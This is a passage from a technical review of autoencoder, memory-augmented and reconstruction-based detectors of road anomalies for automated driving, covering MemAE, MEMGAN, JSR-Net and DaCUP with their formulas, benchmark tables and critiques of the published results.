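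Training could instead force the encodings of normal and anomalous images apart. In *Conditioning Latent-Space Clusters for Real-World Anomaly Classification*, Bogdoll, Pavlitska and colleagues tried this with a variational autoencoder for street scenes. Such a network normally pulls all its encodings towards one chosen distribution, but theirs used two, one for normal images and one for images with anomalies, and was trained on examples of both. They then classified the test images with k-means, a clustering method that assigns each encoding to the nearest of several centres.

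The normal images came from Cityscapes. The anomalous training images came from Lost and Found and RoadAnomaly21, and the team also tested on a small public sample from Fishyscapes. They shrank all the training images to 256 by 256 pixels.

This method does not rely on poor reconstructions, so the researchers had no reason to limit the size of the encoding. They even trained the network to produce sharper reconstructions. An encoding of 512 × 4 × 4 = 8,192 values produced better reconstructions and better clusters than one of 64 × 4 × 4 = 1,024. The recommendation to narrow the bottleneck therefore applies to scores based on reconstruction error, not to autoencoder detectors in general.

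In its best-known setting the network flagged every anomalous test image, along with 35.6% of the normal ones. This depended on β, here the strength with which training pulls encodings towards the two distributions:

| β | Anomalous images flagged | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 43.3% |
| 0.1 | 96.8% | 32.3% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 35.6% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 40.7% |

The paper states that smaller values of β lead to fewer false positives, but in its own figures the false positive rate rises again when β drops below 0.1. Pushing the centres of the two clusters further apart did not help either, because the resulting structure was unsuitable for telling normal images from anomalous ones.

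The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks. The team removed Lost and Found images with fewer than 3,000 anomalous pixels, about 0.14% of the original frame, which excluded the smallest obstacles. Every training image from Cityscapes was normal and every one from the other two collections was anomalous, so the network could have learned to recognise a parking lot or a different camera instead of an object. Fishyscapes is a better check because its pasted objects appear in Cityscapes scenes, but only 30 of its images were available and the published rates don't separate them from the rest.

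Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, the method also needs examples of anomalous objects. Klaus (2022), in *Anomaly Detection in the Latent Space of VAEs*, the bachelor's thesis behind the paper, warns that simply training a model on anomalies fails because no dataset can include every kind. Using two clusters may not avoid this problem, since nothing in the training ensures that the network places an object unlike any of its anomalous examples on the anomalous side. Bogdoll, Pavlitska and colleagues consider the false positive rate too high for production cars and suggest using the method to pick out frames for a person to review.

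## Rebuilding from stored normal patterns: the memory-augmented autoencoder

A detector that measures latent distance still passes every encoding to its decoder, which may copy an unfamiliar object well. Gong and colleagues' memory-augmented autoencoder, MemAE, stores a list of vectors learned from normal data, called memory items. Its decoder receives a weighted average of the items most similar to the encoding, instead of the encoding itself. If the items represent only normal patterns, the copy should look normal too, so an unfamiliar object should have a large reconstruction error.

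A memory can stop the linear autoencoder that averages two coordinates from copying the distant point (100, 100) without error. The autoencoder copies this point because nothing prevents the encoding from reaching 100. If a memory holds only encodings between 0 and 2, the range of the training data, and the decoder receives a weighted average of them, that average also lies between 0 and 2. The reconstruction then can't go beyond (2, 2), so the mean squared error on (100, 100) is at least 98² = 9,604.

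### How MemAE builds a copy

The memory has N items, m₁ to m_N, each with as many values as the encoding z. MemAE uses the encoding as a query and computes its cosine similarity to every item:

$$d(z,m_i)=\frac{z\,m_i^T}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert m_i\rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Their lengths make no difference. A softmax then turns the similarities into weights that add up to one:

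$$w_i=\frac{\exp(d(z,m_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(d(z,m_j))}$$

This gives every item some weight, and a complex mix of many items, each with a small weight, might still reproduce an anomaly. Gong and colleagues therefore apply hard shrinkage, which sets to zero every weight that is not above a threshold λ:

$$\hat w_i=\begin{cases}w_i & \text{if } w_i>\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The sudden jump at λ is awkward for training, which works by following gradients, so the network computes a continuous version:

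$$\hat w_i=\frac{\max(w_i-\lambda,0)}{|w_i-\lambda|+\epsilon}\,w_i$$

Here ε is a very small positive number. The fraction is almost 1 for weights clearly above the threshold and exactly 0 for those below it. The surviving weights no longer add up to one, so MemAE divides each of them by their sum. The decoder g then builds the copy x′ from the weighted average:

$$\hat z=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat w_i m_i,\qquad x'=g(\hat z)$$

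Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the memory items together. For each training image, it minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a small multiple of the entropy of the weights:

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\hat w_i\log\hat w_i$$

The entropy is 0 when a single item has all the weight and log N when all items share it equally, so this term favours copies built from few items. Gong and colleagues set α to 0.0002 in all their experiments. During training, an image changes only the items with a non-zero weight for it. Because each copy can use only a few items, each item has to represent a pattern that is common in the training data. The memory stays fixed after training.

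### One match among 2,000 items

Suppose that the memory has 2,000 items, one of which matches the encoding perfectly, with a similarity of 1, while the other 1,999 have a similarity of 0. The softmax gives the match a weight of

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+1999\,e^0}=\frac{2.718}{2001.718}\approx 0.00136$$

and each other item a weight of 1/2001.718, or about 0.0004996. The match has the largest weight, but it contributes only 0.14% of the mix. Without shrinkage, the decoder would receive little more than the average of the whole memory.

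A threshold of 1/2000 = 0.0005 is just high enough to remove the other 1,999 items. After the division, the match has a weight of 1, and the decoder receives only that item.

Gong and colleagues recommend a threshold between 1/N and 3/N, but a threshold of 3/2000, or 0.0015, would remove the match as well and leave nothing to decode. In general, an item passes a threshold of 3/N only if the exponential of its similarity is more than three times the average exponential across all memory items. A perfect match has a similarity of 1, and e¹ is about 2.718, so it passes only when enough other items have negative similarities.

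At the lower end of the range, shrinkage may remove too few items, because a threshold of 1/N keeps every item whose exponentiated similarity is above average. If half of the items had a similarity of 0.1 and the other half −0.1, a thousand of them would survive. Hard shrinkage therefore produces a sparse mix only if training has arranged the items so that few exceed the threshold for any one encoding, which the entropy term encourages.

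### Results on surveillance video and small images

Gong and colleagues compared MemAE with the same autoencoder without memory and with a version that had memory but neither shrinkage nor the entropy term. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Detector | UCSD-Ped2 | CUHK Avenue | ShanghaiTech | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.917 | 0.810 | 0.697 | 0.962 | 0.571 |
| With memory, not sparse | 0.929 | 0.821 | 0.688 | 0.973 | 0.606 |
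| MemAE | 0.941 | 0.833 | 0.712 | 0.975 | 0.609 |

The first three collections are surveillance video. UCSD-Ped2 shows a pedestrian walkway, where vehicles and bicycles are the anomalies. CUHK Avenue includes people running and throwing things, and ShanghaiTech covers 13 scenes. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the researchers treated one class as normal and the others as anomalous, and averaged the results over all ten choices.

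MemAE did best on all five datasets, but by varying margins. On UCSD-Ped2, it cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs by more than a quarter, from 8.3% to 5.9%. On ShanghaiTech, the share fell only from 30.3% to 28.8%, and memory without sparsity did worse than no memory. MemAE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was still poor, at 0.609.

On UCSD-Ped2, removing shrinkage lowered MemAE's AUROC from 0.941 to 0.932, and removing the entropy term lowered it to 0.937. An autoencoder with no memory, trained to keep most of its encoding values near zero, reached 0.929, achieving about half of MemAE's improvement over the plain autoencoder. Some of the benefit therefore comes from restricting the encoding, which does not require stored patterns.

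In one frame from UCSD-Ped2, the plain autoencoder reconstructed a vehicle and a bicycle on the walkway well, and its errors were scattered over the picture. With the memory added, MemAE's largest errors fell on those two objects. Both networks took about 0.026 seconds per frame on a consumer graphics card, so the extra computation was negligible.

These results come from fixed cameras, which makes the task much easier than driving. A camera above a walkway records the same background in every frame, so the memory has to cover only that background and the people crossing it, whereas the background keeps changing for a camera in a moving car. The video scores also share a weakness with those in the dashcam study by Haresh and colleagues, because Gong and colleagues rescaled the errors within each video, which a live monitor can't do. Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert Ensemble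 for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors*, dropped this rescaling from their tests on driving video to measure performance more realistically.

### Whole images, local patches and the size of the memory

The clearest demonstration of MemAE uses handwritten digits. After training on 5s, the network turned a 9 into a 5 of similar shape, while the autoencoder without memory reproduced the 9. When Gong and colleagues trained MemAE on 9s and decoded single memory items, each produced a blurry 9. Each item in this network evidently represents a complete 9, so decoding any one of them can produce only a 9.

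For video, Gong and colleagues made each memory item represent a small area of the clip, because storing complete scenes would require an item for every arrangement of people on the walkway. The network takes 16 greyscale frames at a time and has 2,000 items, each representing one position on the encoding grid. The network retrieves items separately for each position.

This lets the memory represent many more scenes, including abnormal ones. If the small Volvo Cars network had such a memory, each of the 40 × 24 = 960 positions on its grid could retrieve any of the 2,000 items, regardless of what its neighbours retrieved. The corner of an unfamiliar truck could retrieve an item learned from the corner of a building, and its flat side an item learned from a plain wall, so the memory could rebuild the truck entirely from normal items. Like the autoencoder that Yoon and colleagues tested on digits,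 a memory of patches does not check whether the parts belong together. The filters of a deep encoder cover more than one block of the image, so each item carries some information about its surroundings, but nobody seems to have measured how much this helps.

There may also be no number of memory items that lets the network reconstruct ordinary streets well and unfamiliar objects badly. With too few items, the network can't reproduce the variety of ordinary roads, and normal frames get high errors. But a memory with enough items for every kind of shopfront, vehicle, tree and road marking also contains most of the parts needed to reconstruct an unfamiliar object.

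Bouman and Heskes write that a memory can help limit the copying of inputs far from the training data, but severely reduces the network's ability to reconstruct and makes training much more complex. They give no figures for this. Gong and colleagues, however, report that MemAE is insensitive to memory size once the memory is large enough.

These two claims are compatible because Bouman and Heskes refer to the quality of the copies, while Gong and colleagues measured AUROC. AUROC can rise even if all the copies get worse, as long as the copies of anomalies get worse by more. Gong and colleagues also tested memory size only on UCSD-Ped2, which shows one walkway, so their finding that a few thousand items are enough tells us little about how many a city would need.

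### Ten items and a decoder that can bypass them

Park, Noh and Ham (2020), in *Learning Memory-guided Normality for Anomaly Detection*, reduced the memory from 2,000 items to ten. Their encoder turns a frame of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 positions with 512 values each, and each position is a separate query q. Two additional training terms keep the few items useful. The first, the compactness loss, pulls each query towards its nearest item p₁. By itself it tends to make all the items alike, so the second, the separateness loss, also takes account of the second-nearest item p₂:

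$$\max\big(\lVert q-p_1\rVert-\lVert q-p_2\rVert+\alpha,\;0\big)$$

Here α is a margin, which Park and colleagues set to 1. The penalty is zero when the second-nearest item is at least α farther away than the nearest, so training pushes the items apart.

The anomaly score combines the reconstruction error with the average distance from each query to its nearest memory item. This distance resembles the latent distance of Denouden and colleagues, but it uses ten centres instead of one, which suits data that form several groups. On UCSD-Ped2, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.890 for reconstruction error alone.

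The memory also keeps changing during use. If a test frame has a low enough error, the system treats it as normal and uses the frame's queries to update the memory items, which lets them adapt to changes such as different lighting. On the road this could make a failure worse, because a truck that the network copies well would have a low error, and the system would add the truck's features to its memory of normal patterns.

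A more serious weakness is that the decoder receives the original queries alongside the items retrieved from memory. The queries alone contain 32 × 32 × 512 = 524,288 values, more than twice as many as the input colour frame. The decoder therefore has enough information to copy an unfamiliar object, and nothing forces it to use the memory.

Stephen and Menon (2021) tried to reproduce the results in *Re Learning Memory Guided Normality for Anomaly Detection*. Park and colleagues had released code only for a related network that predicts the next video frame from the previous four, so Stephen and Menon adapted it to reconstruct single frames. The table compares the published AUROC with what Stephen and Menon obtained at the recommended settings.

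| Frame reconstruction | UCSD-Ped2 | CUHK Avenue | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, without memory | 0.864 | 0.806 | 0.658 |
| Published, with memory | 0.902 | 0.828 | 0.698 |
| Reproduced, without memory | 0.885 | 0.811 | 0.677 |
| Reproduced, with memory | 0.873 | 0.831 | 0.641 |

In the reproduction, memory improved results on one dataset and worsened them on two. Tuning the settings almost closed the gap on UCSD-Ped2 but not on ShanghaiTech.

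Stephen and Menon then counted how many of the ten items their trained frame-prediction network used. It used nine on CUHK Avenue, six on UCSD-Ped2 and only one on ShanghaiTech, the most varied of the three. With a single item in use, the memory adds the same vector everywhere, for normal and abnormal frames alike. When they added a training term that forced the reconstruction network to use all ten items equally, its AUROC on ShanghaiTech rose from 0.641 to 0.711.

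They don't consider this a proper solution, and it would suit road images badly, since asphalt and sky fill much of the frame and there is no reason to divide the memory equally between them and rarer patterns. But the result shows that varied training data doesn't necessarily produce varied memory items.

Stephen and Menon's experiments also support the suspicion that skip connections encourage an identity shortcut. When they added skip connections to the reconstruction network, it quickly learned to copy any input almost perfectly, normal or not. Park and colleagues had left these connections out because they feared this would happen. Stephen and Menon prevented the copying by corrupting a quarter of the input with black and white specks and training the network to restore the clean frame. This raised the AUROC on UCSD-Ped2 to 0.922. The improvement was about as large as the one Park and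 colleagues reported from the memory, although it comes from the best of Stephen and Menon's runs.

The frame-prediction network kept its skip connections. Stephen and Menon replaced the deep features and all but the first skip connection with zeros, ones or random numbers, and the predicted frames looked the same. The memory evidently had little effect on the output.

### MEMGAN and the convex hull

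*Memory Augmented Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical reason why a memory should work. Its system, MEMGAN, adds a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real pairs of images and encodings from generated ones. The encoder and the generator, which acts as the decoder, learn to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable.

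The generated pairs start from random weighted averages of the memory items. The set of all such averages is the items' convex hull, which for three items in a plane is the triangle with the items at its corners. If training succeeds completely, the encodings of normal images fill this hull, with the items at its corners. When an encoding lies outside the hull, MEMGAN replaces it with a point in it before decoding, so the copy should differ from the original.

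The proof shows that normal encodings lie inside the hull, assuming perfect training and a large enough memory. A detector also needs abnormal encodings to lie outside, which the proof does not show and could not, because training uses no abnormal images. Yang and colleagues call the property a strong guarantee of detection, but their evidence for abnormal images is a set of two-dimensional plots of encoded digits. They acknowledge that the plotting method distorts the shape of the data, which makes firm conclusions difficult.

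A convex hull also includes any gaps between clusters of normal data, such as day and night images. A memory can therefore stop the autoencoder from copying inputs far outside the data while still letting it copy inputs between clusters, the other failure that Bouman and Heskes observed. MemAE's sparsity should help because it discourages blends of many items, but it may still allow an equal blend of two.

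On MNIST, MEMGAN had an average AUROC of 0.965, against 0.952 for MemAE. On CIFAR-10, MEMGAN averaged 0.648 and MemAE 0.565. A one-class network without a decoder, the kind Haresh and colleagues tried on dashcam video, also reached 0.648 on CIFAR-10, so MEMGAN's memory gave it no advantage there over a method that doesn't reconstruct its input.

The MemAE average of 0.565 is well below the 0.609 that Gong and colleagues reported for their own system. The gap may be due to the two teams dividing the images differently, but it is larger than the improvement that Gong and colleagues attribute to memory on this dataset.

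The results for individual classes are even less encouraging for driving. MemAE had an AUROC of 0.362 when automobiles were the normal class and 0.381 when trucks were. Both scores are below chance, which means that images of other things, such as birds and ships, usually had lower reconstruction errors than the kind of vehicle the network had trained on. MEMGAN did better, with 0.656 for trucks and 0.525 for automobiles, but 0.525 is barely above chance.

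Yang and colleagues also found that the size of the memory hardly mattered. With 25, 50, 100 or 200 items, MEMGAN's AUROC for the digit 5 stayed between 0.932 and 0.937, and it varied even less for 0 and 1. Like the test on UCSD-Ped2, this test used very uniform normal data, so 25 items may well be enough to cover the ways of writing a 5.

### Footage from moving vehicles

Memory-augmented models have been applied to driving video, but mainly to detect unusual motion. In *A Memory-Augmented Multi-Task Collaborative Framework for Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe their system as the first to use a memory network for detecting accidents in driving videos. They explain that methods developed for surveillance transfer badly because camera movement and lighting changes alter the whole picture. Ji and colleagues list MemAE among the surveillance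 methods that often perform worse in driving scenes for similar reasons.

Liang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reconstructing optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of the image moves between two frames. Their model's memory stores features of normal motion, combining the flow of the whole frame with the movement of individual road users. They base the anomaly score on the error in the reconstructed flow and on how much the predicted positions of those road users vary.

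This makes sense for collisions but is poorly suited to debris. A flat piece of tyre on the road moves through the image almost exactly as the surrounding asphalt does, so its flow looks normal however strange the object is.

Bogdoll, Imhof and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection for Anomalous Scenarios in Autonomous Driving*, tested a memory autoencoder more directly. They adapted a surveillance system that reconstructs optical flow and predicts the next frame. The reconstruction uses memory modules at several levels and skip connections between encoder and decoder. They trained the system on more than 30,000 frames of normal driving in CARLA, then tested it on 13 simulated drives from AnoVox, a road anomaly detection dataset. In these drives, the vehicle ahead sometimes braked suddenly.

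Before the team fine-tuned the two parts together, the memory autoencoder alone had a frame-level AUROC of 0.675, and adding frame prediction raised this to 0.810. Both figures assume perfect bounding boxes around the vehicles. With perfect boxes, the fine-tuned system had an AUROC of 0.791, using either the combined score or flow error alone. With boxes from an ordinary object detector, the system's AUROC fell to 0.670. The study didn't test a version without memory, so its results can't show whether the memory helped.

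It also can't show whether the system would notice an unfamiliar object. The network examines only the contents of boxes around detected vehicles, and Bogdoll and colleagues set the score of every pixel outside these boxes to zero. A mattress on the road would have no box, so its score would be zero. The method depends on an object detector recognising the object first, and that step fails with unknown objects.

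A limited literature search, including work from 2025 and 2026, found no test of a memory-augmented autoencoder on unfamiliar objects filmed from a moving vehicle. The wider field of visual anomaly detection is also new to driving. *AD4AD* (2026) compares eight of the field's methods on AnoVox and describes itself as the first systematic evaluation of this kind for autonomous driving.

The Volvo Cars images would suit a first test of memory. Researchers could add a memory between the small network's encoder and decoder, leave out the skip connections, and vary the number of memory items from ten to several thousand. Measuring reconstruction error separately for the vehicles and the road would show whether any memory size makes the network reconstruct cars poorly while still reconstructing the highway well.

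## Reconstructing the road and nothing else: JSR-Net

A narrow bottleneck or a memory may lead an autoencoder to reconstruct unfamiliar objects badly, but its training doesn't require this. Vojir and colleagues trained their detector, JSR-Net, to reconstruct the road surface accurately and everything else inaccurately. Yoon and colleagues also trained their normalised autoencoder to reconstruct some inputs badly, but it has to search for those inputs. JSR-Net gets such inputs from Cityscapes, whose labels identify every pixel that isn't road.

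Like the Boltzmann machine for highway patches, JSR-Net only has to model the road, a task that suits a small encoding. Objects on the road are also the ones a car is most likely to hit.

### Four values for 256 pixels

JSR-Net is an add-on to a segmentation network that a car may already have. Vojir and colleagues trained DeepLabV3, a standard design, on Cityscapes and then froze its weights. Its backbone, which extracts features from the image, serves as the encoder. Another block processes these features at several scales to give each position some information about its surroundings. It reduces the features to four maps, which form the bottleneck. The decoder doubles the width and height of these maps four times and outputs a colour image.

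Four doublings of the encoding's height and width produce the full image size, so the encoding is one-sixteenth as tall and wide as the image. Each position in the encoding holds four values and represents a block with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, so there is one encoding value for every 192 colour values in the image. SelfOracle's convolutional autoencoder has one for every 12.

Four values can encode a block of plain colour but not one with a sharp edge, so whether the decoder copies the flat side of a crate depends on the training.

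### Comparing small windows

JSR-Net compares the image and its copy with the structural similarity index measure (SSIM), which works on small windows instead of single pixels. For a window u in the copy and the matching window v in the image, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(u,v)=\frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v+c_1)(2\sigma_{uv}+c_2)}{(\mu_u^2+\mu_v^2+c_1)(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+c_2)}$$

μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² is its variance and σᵤᵥ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows are light and dark in the same places. The constants c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009 prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and windows with unrelated textures score close to 0. JSR-Net uses windows of 11 by 11 pixels and averages the results for the three colours.

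Invented examples show how SSIM differs from squared error. The road has a mean brightness of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for gravel and 0.01 for smooth asphalt.

| Window in the image | Copy | Squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | Same texture, 0.1 too bright | 0.0100 | 0.98 |
| Gravel | Flat grey of the right brightness | 0.0025 | 0.26 |
| Smooth asphalt | Flat grey of the right brightness | 0.0001 | 0.90 |
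| Plain crate, 0.1 lighter than the road | Smooth asphalt | 0.0101 | 0.89 |

Squared error is four times higher for a copy that is slightly too bright than for one that has lost all its texture, but the bright copy scores much better on SSIM. SSIM therefore suits roads, where the light changes constantly. Gravel could be a problem, though, because four values per block can't record every pebble, and a flat copy of normal gravel has an SSIM of only 0.26.

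The crate example shows that SSIM isn't enough by itself. The decoder has replaced the crate with asphalt, as a detector's designer would hope, but the middle of the crate scores almost as well as the real road. Only windows that overlap the crate's edges would reveal it. If the decoder instead filled the crate with a strong random texture (standard deviation 0.2), the SSIM would drop to about 0.02.

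### A loss that penalises good copies

The reconstruction loss pushes the decoder towards such obvious mismatches:

$$L_R=\frac{1}{2|M_r|}\sum_{\text{road}}\max(0,\,1-\mathrm{SSIM}-\xi)+\frac{1}{2|M_a|}\sum_{\text{not road}}\max(0,\,\mathrm{SSIM}-\xi)$$

|Mᵣ| and |Mₐ| are the numbers of road and non-road pixels, so both areas count equally whatever their size. The small constant ξ, set to 0.001, lets training ignore tiny deviations. If the SSIM is 0.95 on the road and 0.10 elsewhere, the loss is (0.049 + 0.099)/2 = 0.074. A network that copied the whole image perfectly would have a loss of about 0.5, the same as one that copied nothing. The identity shortcut, which an ordinary autoencoder's training rewards, is therefore a poor solution here.

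The 2021 paper prints the two terms the other way round. If SSIM meant similarity there, the loss would penalise similarity on the road and dissimilarity elsewhere, training the network to reconstruct the road badly and everything else well. The surrounding text describes the opposite aim, so the formula makes sense only if SSIM denotes dissimilarity. *Image-Consistent Detection of Road Anomalies as Unpredictable Patches* (Vojíř and Matas, 2023) gives the loss in the form above, which suggests that the error is in the notation, not the method.

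JSR-Net gets its final score from a small coupling network, which combines the reconstruction error with the segmentation network's 19 class logits and labels each pixel as road or anomaly. To train the coupling network, JSR-Net adds cross-entropy, a standard classification loss computed against the correct labels, to the reconstruction loss.

### Random polygons as stand-in obstacles

The lower part of an ordinary street image is mostly road, so a network could learn to classify anything there as road. To prevent this, Vojir and colleagues pasted up to ten random shapes onto the road in their training images and labelled them as anomalies. Each shape is a convex polygon drawn around random points in a box whose sides measure 32 to 256 pixels. Some polygons contain a piece of the same image from outside the road, and the rest a random colour with noise.

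JSR-Net thus relies on its decoder treating a real mattress as it treated the cars, walls and polygons in training, and nothing guarantees that it will. An ordinary autoencoder relies instead on its decoder failing on an unfamiliar object because the object is new. Vojíř and Matas mention an objection of principle, that training on anomalies contradicts itself, because something a network has trained on is no longer new to it. But the polygons don't have to resemble real obstacles if they teach the network that whatever interrupts the road surface isn't road.

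Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that pasting objects from other image collections teaches detectors to look for unusual textures. Such detectors then struggle with a traffic cone or a bin in the driving lane, because it looks familiar and only its position is wrong. JSR-Net's polygons avoid part of this problem, since some of them contain texture from the same street. LARAD goes further, moving whole objects from the background of Cityscapes scenes onto the road. Mu, Chen and Xu produced more than 6,000 such images and had people remove the implausible ones.

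### Which parts of the system matter

Vojir and colleagues tested JSR-Net on Lost and Found, Road Anomaly, the Fishyscapes part of Lost and Found, and Road Obstacles, a set of 105 images from a car-mounted camera. They scored only the pixels in the road area. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network alone | 0.319 | 71.5% |
| Reconstruction error alone | 0.622 | 19.4% |
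| The two multiplied together | 0.789 | 5.9% |
| Trained coupling, no reconstruction loss | 0.791 | 4.9% |
| Full system | 0.829 | 5.1% |
| Full system, squared error instead of SSIM | 0.695 | 10.2% |
| Full system, no pasted polygons | 0.609 | 11.5% |

The polygons improved AP more than any other single design choice. Removing them lowered AP by 0.220 (the paper reports 20.0 percentage points, but its figures differ by 22.0) and left the full system slightly worse than reconstruction error alone. Replacing SSIM with squared error lowered AP by 0.134.

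The version without a reconstruction loss is harder to reconcile with the idea behind the method. Its only training target was the final label, so its decoder was never directly trained to copy the road well or other things badly. It still reached an AP of 0.791, and adding the reconstruction loss raised AP by only 0.038 and made FPR95 slightly worse. Much of JSR-Net's success may therefore come from ordinary supervised learning with road labels and pasted polygons. A classifier trained on the same labels and polygons without a decoder would help test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

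The versions tested also all use the same bottleneck width, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the bottleneck. The paper presents the small encoding as part of what makes anomalies stand out, but an encoding with four maps may work no better than one with 40, because the loss already penalises good reconstructions of everything except the road.

JSR-Net's results on individual datasets also depend more on the segmentation network than its average AP suggests. The team trained two versions of the same network, one deliberately less well, and built JSR-Net on each. The average AP hardly changed (0.829 and 0.837), but AP on Road Obstacles was 0.739 with the weaker network and 0.840 with the better one. On the Fishyscapes images, AP was higher with the weaker network (0.855) than with the better one (0.783). These images are also a subset of Lost and Found, so the four-dataset average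 counts some scenes twice.

### The price of a road-only detector

Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, JSR-Net requires the artificial anomalies and a label for every training pixel, though each label only has to mark the pixel as road or not road.

JSR-Net also doesn't distinguish unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. Training puts buildings, sky and ordinary cars in the anomaly class along with the polygons, so the output indicates only that something isn't road. This may be enough on the road itself, because a car should avoid familiar obstacles too. Away from the road, an unfamiliar animal on the pavement gets the same label as the wall behind it.

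Scoring only the road area hides this limitation. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) scored PixOOD on both the road area and the whole frame. PixOOD is a later detector, partly by the same Prague researchers, that compares image features with stored examples of each class. On Lost and Found, its AP was 0.875 within the road area but 0.002 over the whole frame, and its FPR95 rose from 1.8% to 70.5%. Obstacles cover only about 0.1% of the frame, so an AP of 0.002 is close to chance.

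The whole-frame test may be somewhat too harsh because it treats everything off the road as normal. De Martino and colleagues describe the dataset as completely labelled, but Chan and colleagues report that it has labels only for the obstacles and the road surface. If so, flagging a strange object on the pavement would count as a false alarm. JSR-Net would probably do no better over the whole frame, since its training teaches it to flag buildings.

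Even on the road, JSR-Net raises false alarms, especially at thin structures such as long cracks and lane markings. These errors are to be expected, because the encoding has only four values per block, too few to represent a thin line at an arbitrary angle. Heavy image compression and dirty windows also make JSR-Net less accurate.

JSR-Net showed a larger weakness on the obstacle track of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, where its AP was 0.281 and its FPR95 28.9%. The track's 327 test images show 31 types of obstacle, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, on surfaces that include dirty and snowy roads. Chan and colleagues keep the labels private so that nobody can tune a detector to them, and they exclude everything outside the road from the score. The track includes the 105 Road Obstacles images, on which JSR-Net had done well, so the 222 newer images probably account for most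 of the drop.

### DaCUP, the successor

Vojíř and Matas blame the small bottleneck, which they consider too simple to represent asphalt, gravel and cobblestones together. Adding BDD100K, which has about four times as many images as Cityscapes, to the training data lowered JSR-Net's AP on the obstacle images from 0.562 to 0.522. (These figures are higher than the official ones because Vojíř and Matas labelled the images themselves and averaged over subsets.) Training on an equal mix of the two datasets, cut down to the size of Cityscapes, raised AP to 0.613, so JSR-Net could make some use of varied roads.

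Their new detector, DaCUP, replaces the four maps with an embedding, a longer list of values for each position. A triplet loss shapes these embeddings:

$$\max\big(\lVert e_a-e_p\rVert-\lVert e_a-e_n\rVert+m,\;0\big)$$

Here eₐ and eₚ are the embeddings of two road positions, eₙ is the embedding of a position off the road, and m is a margin. The loss is zero when the two road embeddings are closer to each other than to the non-road embedding by at least m. Training pairs each road position with a similar one, so gravel and asphalt can form separate groups. With this change and the full training data, AP on the obstacle images was 0.785.

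This is the closest thing to a test of bottleneck width, but it changes both the loss and the encoding. According to the network diagram's caption, the decoder also receives the backbone's features through a skip connection. If so, the embedding no longer limits what the decoder can copy, and the poor reconstructions must come mainly from training.

DaCUP adds two checks. The first averages the embeddings of everything that looks like road in the current image and measures how far each position is from that average. Even if the network has never seen a cobbled street, the stones resemble one another, so they get a small distance and a crate gets a large one. The second check erases suspicious regions, fills them in from their surroundings and compares the result with the original, using features from a pretrained network. The surroundings usually suggest how a lane marking continues but not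 that a crate was there, so the result differs more from the original where there was a crate.

The next table shows the effect of adding these parts one at a time, with the equal mix of training images.

| Version | AP, four datasets | AP, obstacle images | FPR95, obstacle images |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSR-Net | 0.854 | 0.613 | 10.0% |
| With embeddings | 0.876 | 0.630 | 3.9% |
| With distance to the road average | 0.909 | 0.805 | 2.7% |
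| With filling-in (complete DaCUP) | 0.912 | 0.861 | 1.5% |

The third row is an average of four training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.025 for AP on the obstacle images, so its improvement of 0.175 over the second row is far too large to be chance. This is the largest gain in AP, and it comes from measuring distances between embeddings rather than from better reconstruction.

On the official obstacle track, DaCUP reached an AP of 0.815 and an FPR95 of 1.1%, but it still performs poorly on small, distant objects. Vojíř and Matas suspect this is because of the coarse grid, on which an object 16 pixels wide takes up a single position.

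### The obstacle track in 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors perform much better than JSR-Net. The table combines official obstacle-track results reported by Vojíř and Matas, Mu and colleagues, and Delić, Runtas and colleagues (*SAFe*, 2026).

| Detector | Year | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSR-Net | 2021 | 0.281 | 28.9% |
| DaCUP | 2023 | 0.815 | 1.1% |
| PixOOD | 2024 | 0.889 | 0.3% |
| UEM | 2025 | 0.944 | 0.1% |
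| OoDDINO | 2025 | 0.945 | 0.05% |
| FlowCLAS | 2026 | 0.942 | 0.1% |
| LARAD | 2026 | 0.906 | 0.07% |
| SAFe | 2026 | 0.955 | 0.04% |

Small differences between the top scores mean little. The SAFe paper reports an AP of 0.951 for RbA, a 2023 detector, while the LARAD paper reports 0.918 for the same detector. The gap between JSR-Net and the newer group is clear, however, and none of the detectors from PixOOD onwards scores a pixel by how well a network reconstructed it.

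SAFe, for example, starts with features from DINOv3, a large network pretrained without labels. It estimates how probable each feature is for each Cityscapes class and flags the improbable ones. A general segmentation model, SAM3, then groups the flagged positions into objects and removes false alarms in areas it recognises as road, pavement, plants or sky. SAFe needs class labels for training but no artificial anomalies, so a method can do well on this track without the pasted polygons that mattered so much to JSR-Net.

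The comparison isn't an entirely fair test of reconstruction, because the newer detectors also use much better features. One of Delić and colleagues' probability estimators averaged 0.519 AP on three validation sets with features from a network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and 0.687 with DINOv3 features from a network of the same design. Neither their paper nor the LARAD paper tests a road decoder on such features, so these standings don't show how much of JSR-Net's deficit is due to reconstruction itself.

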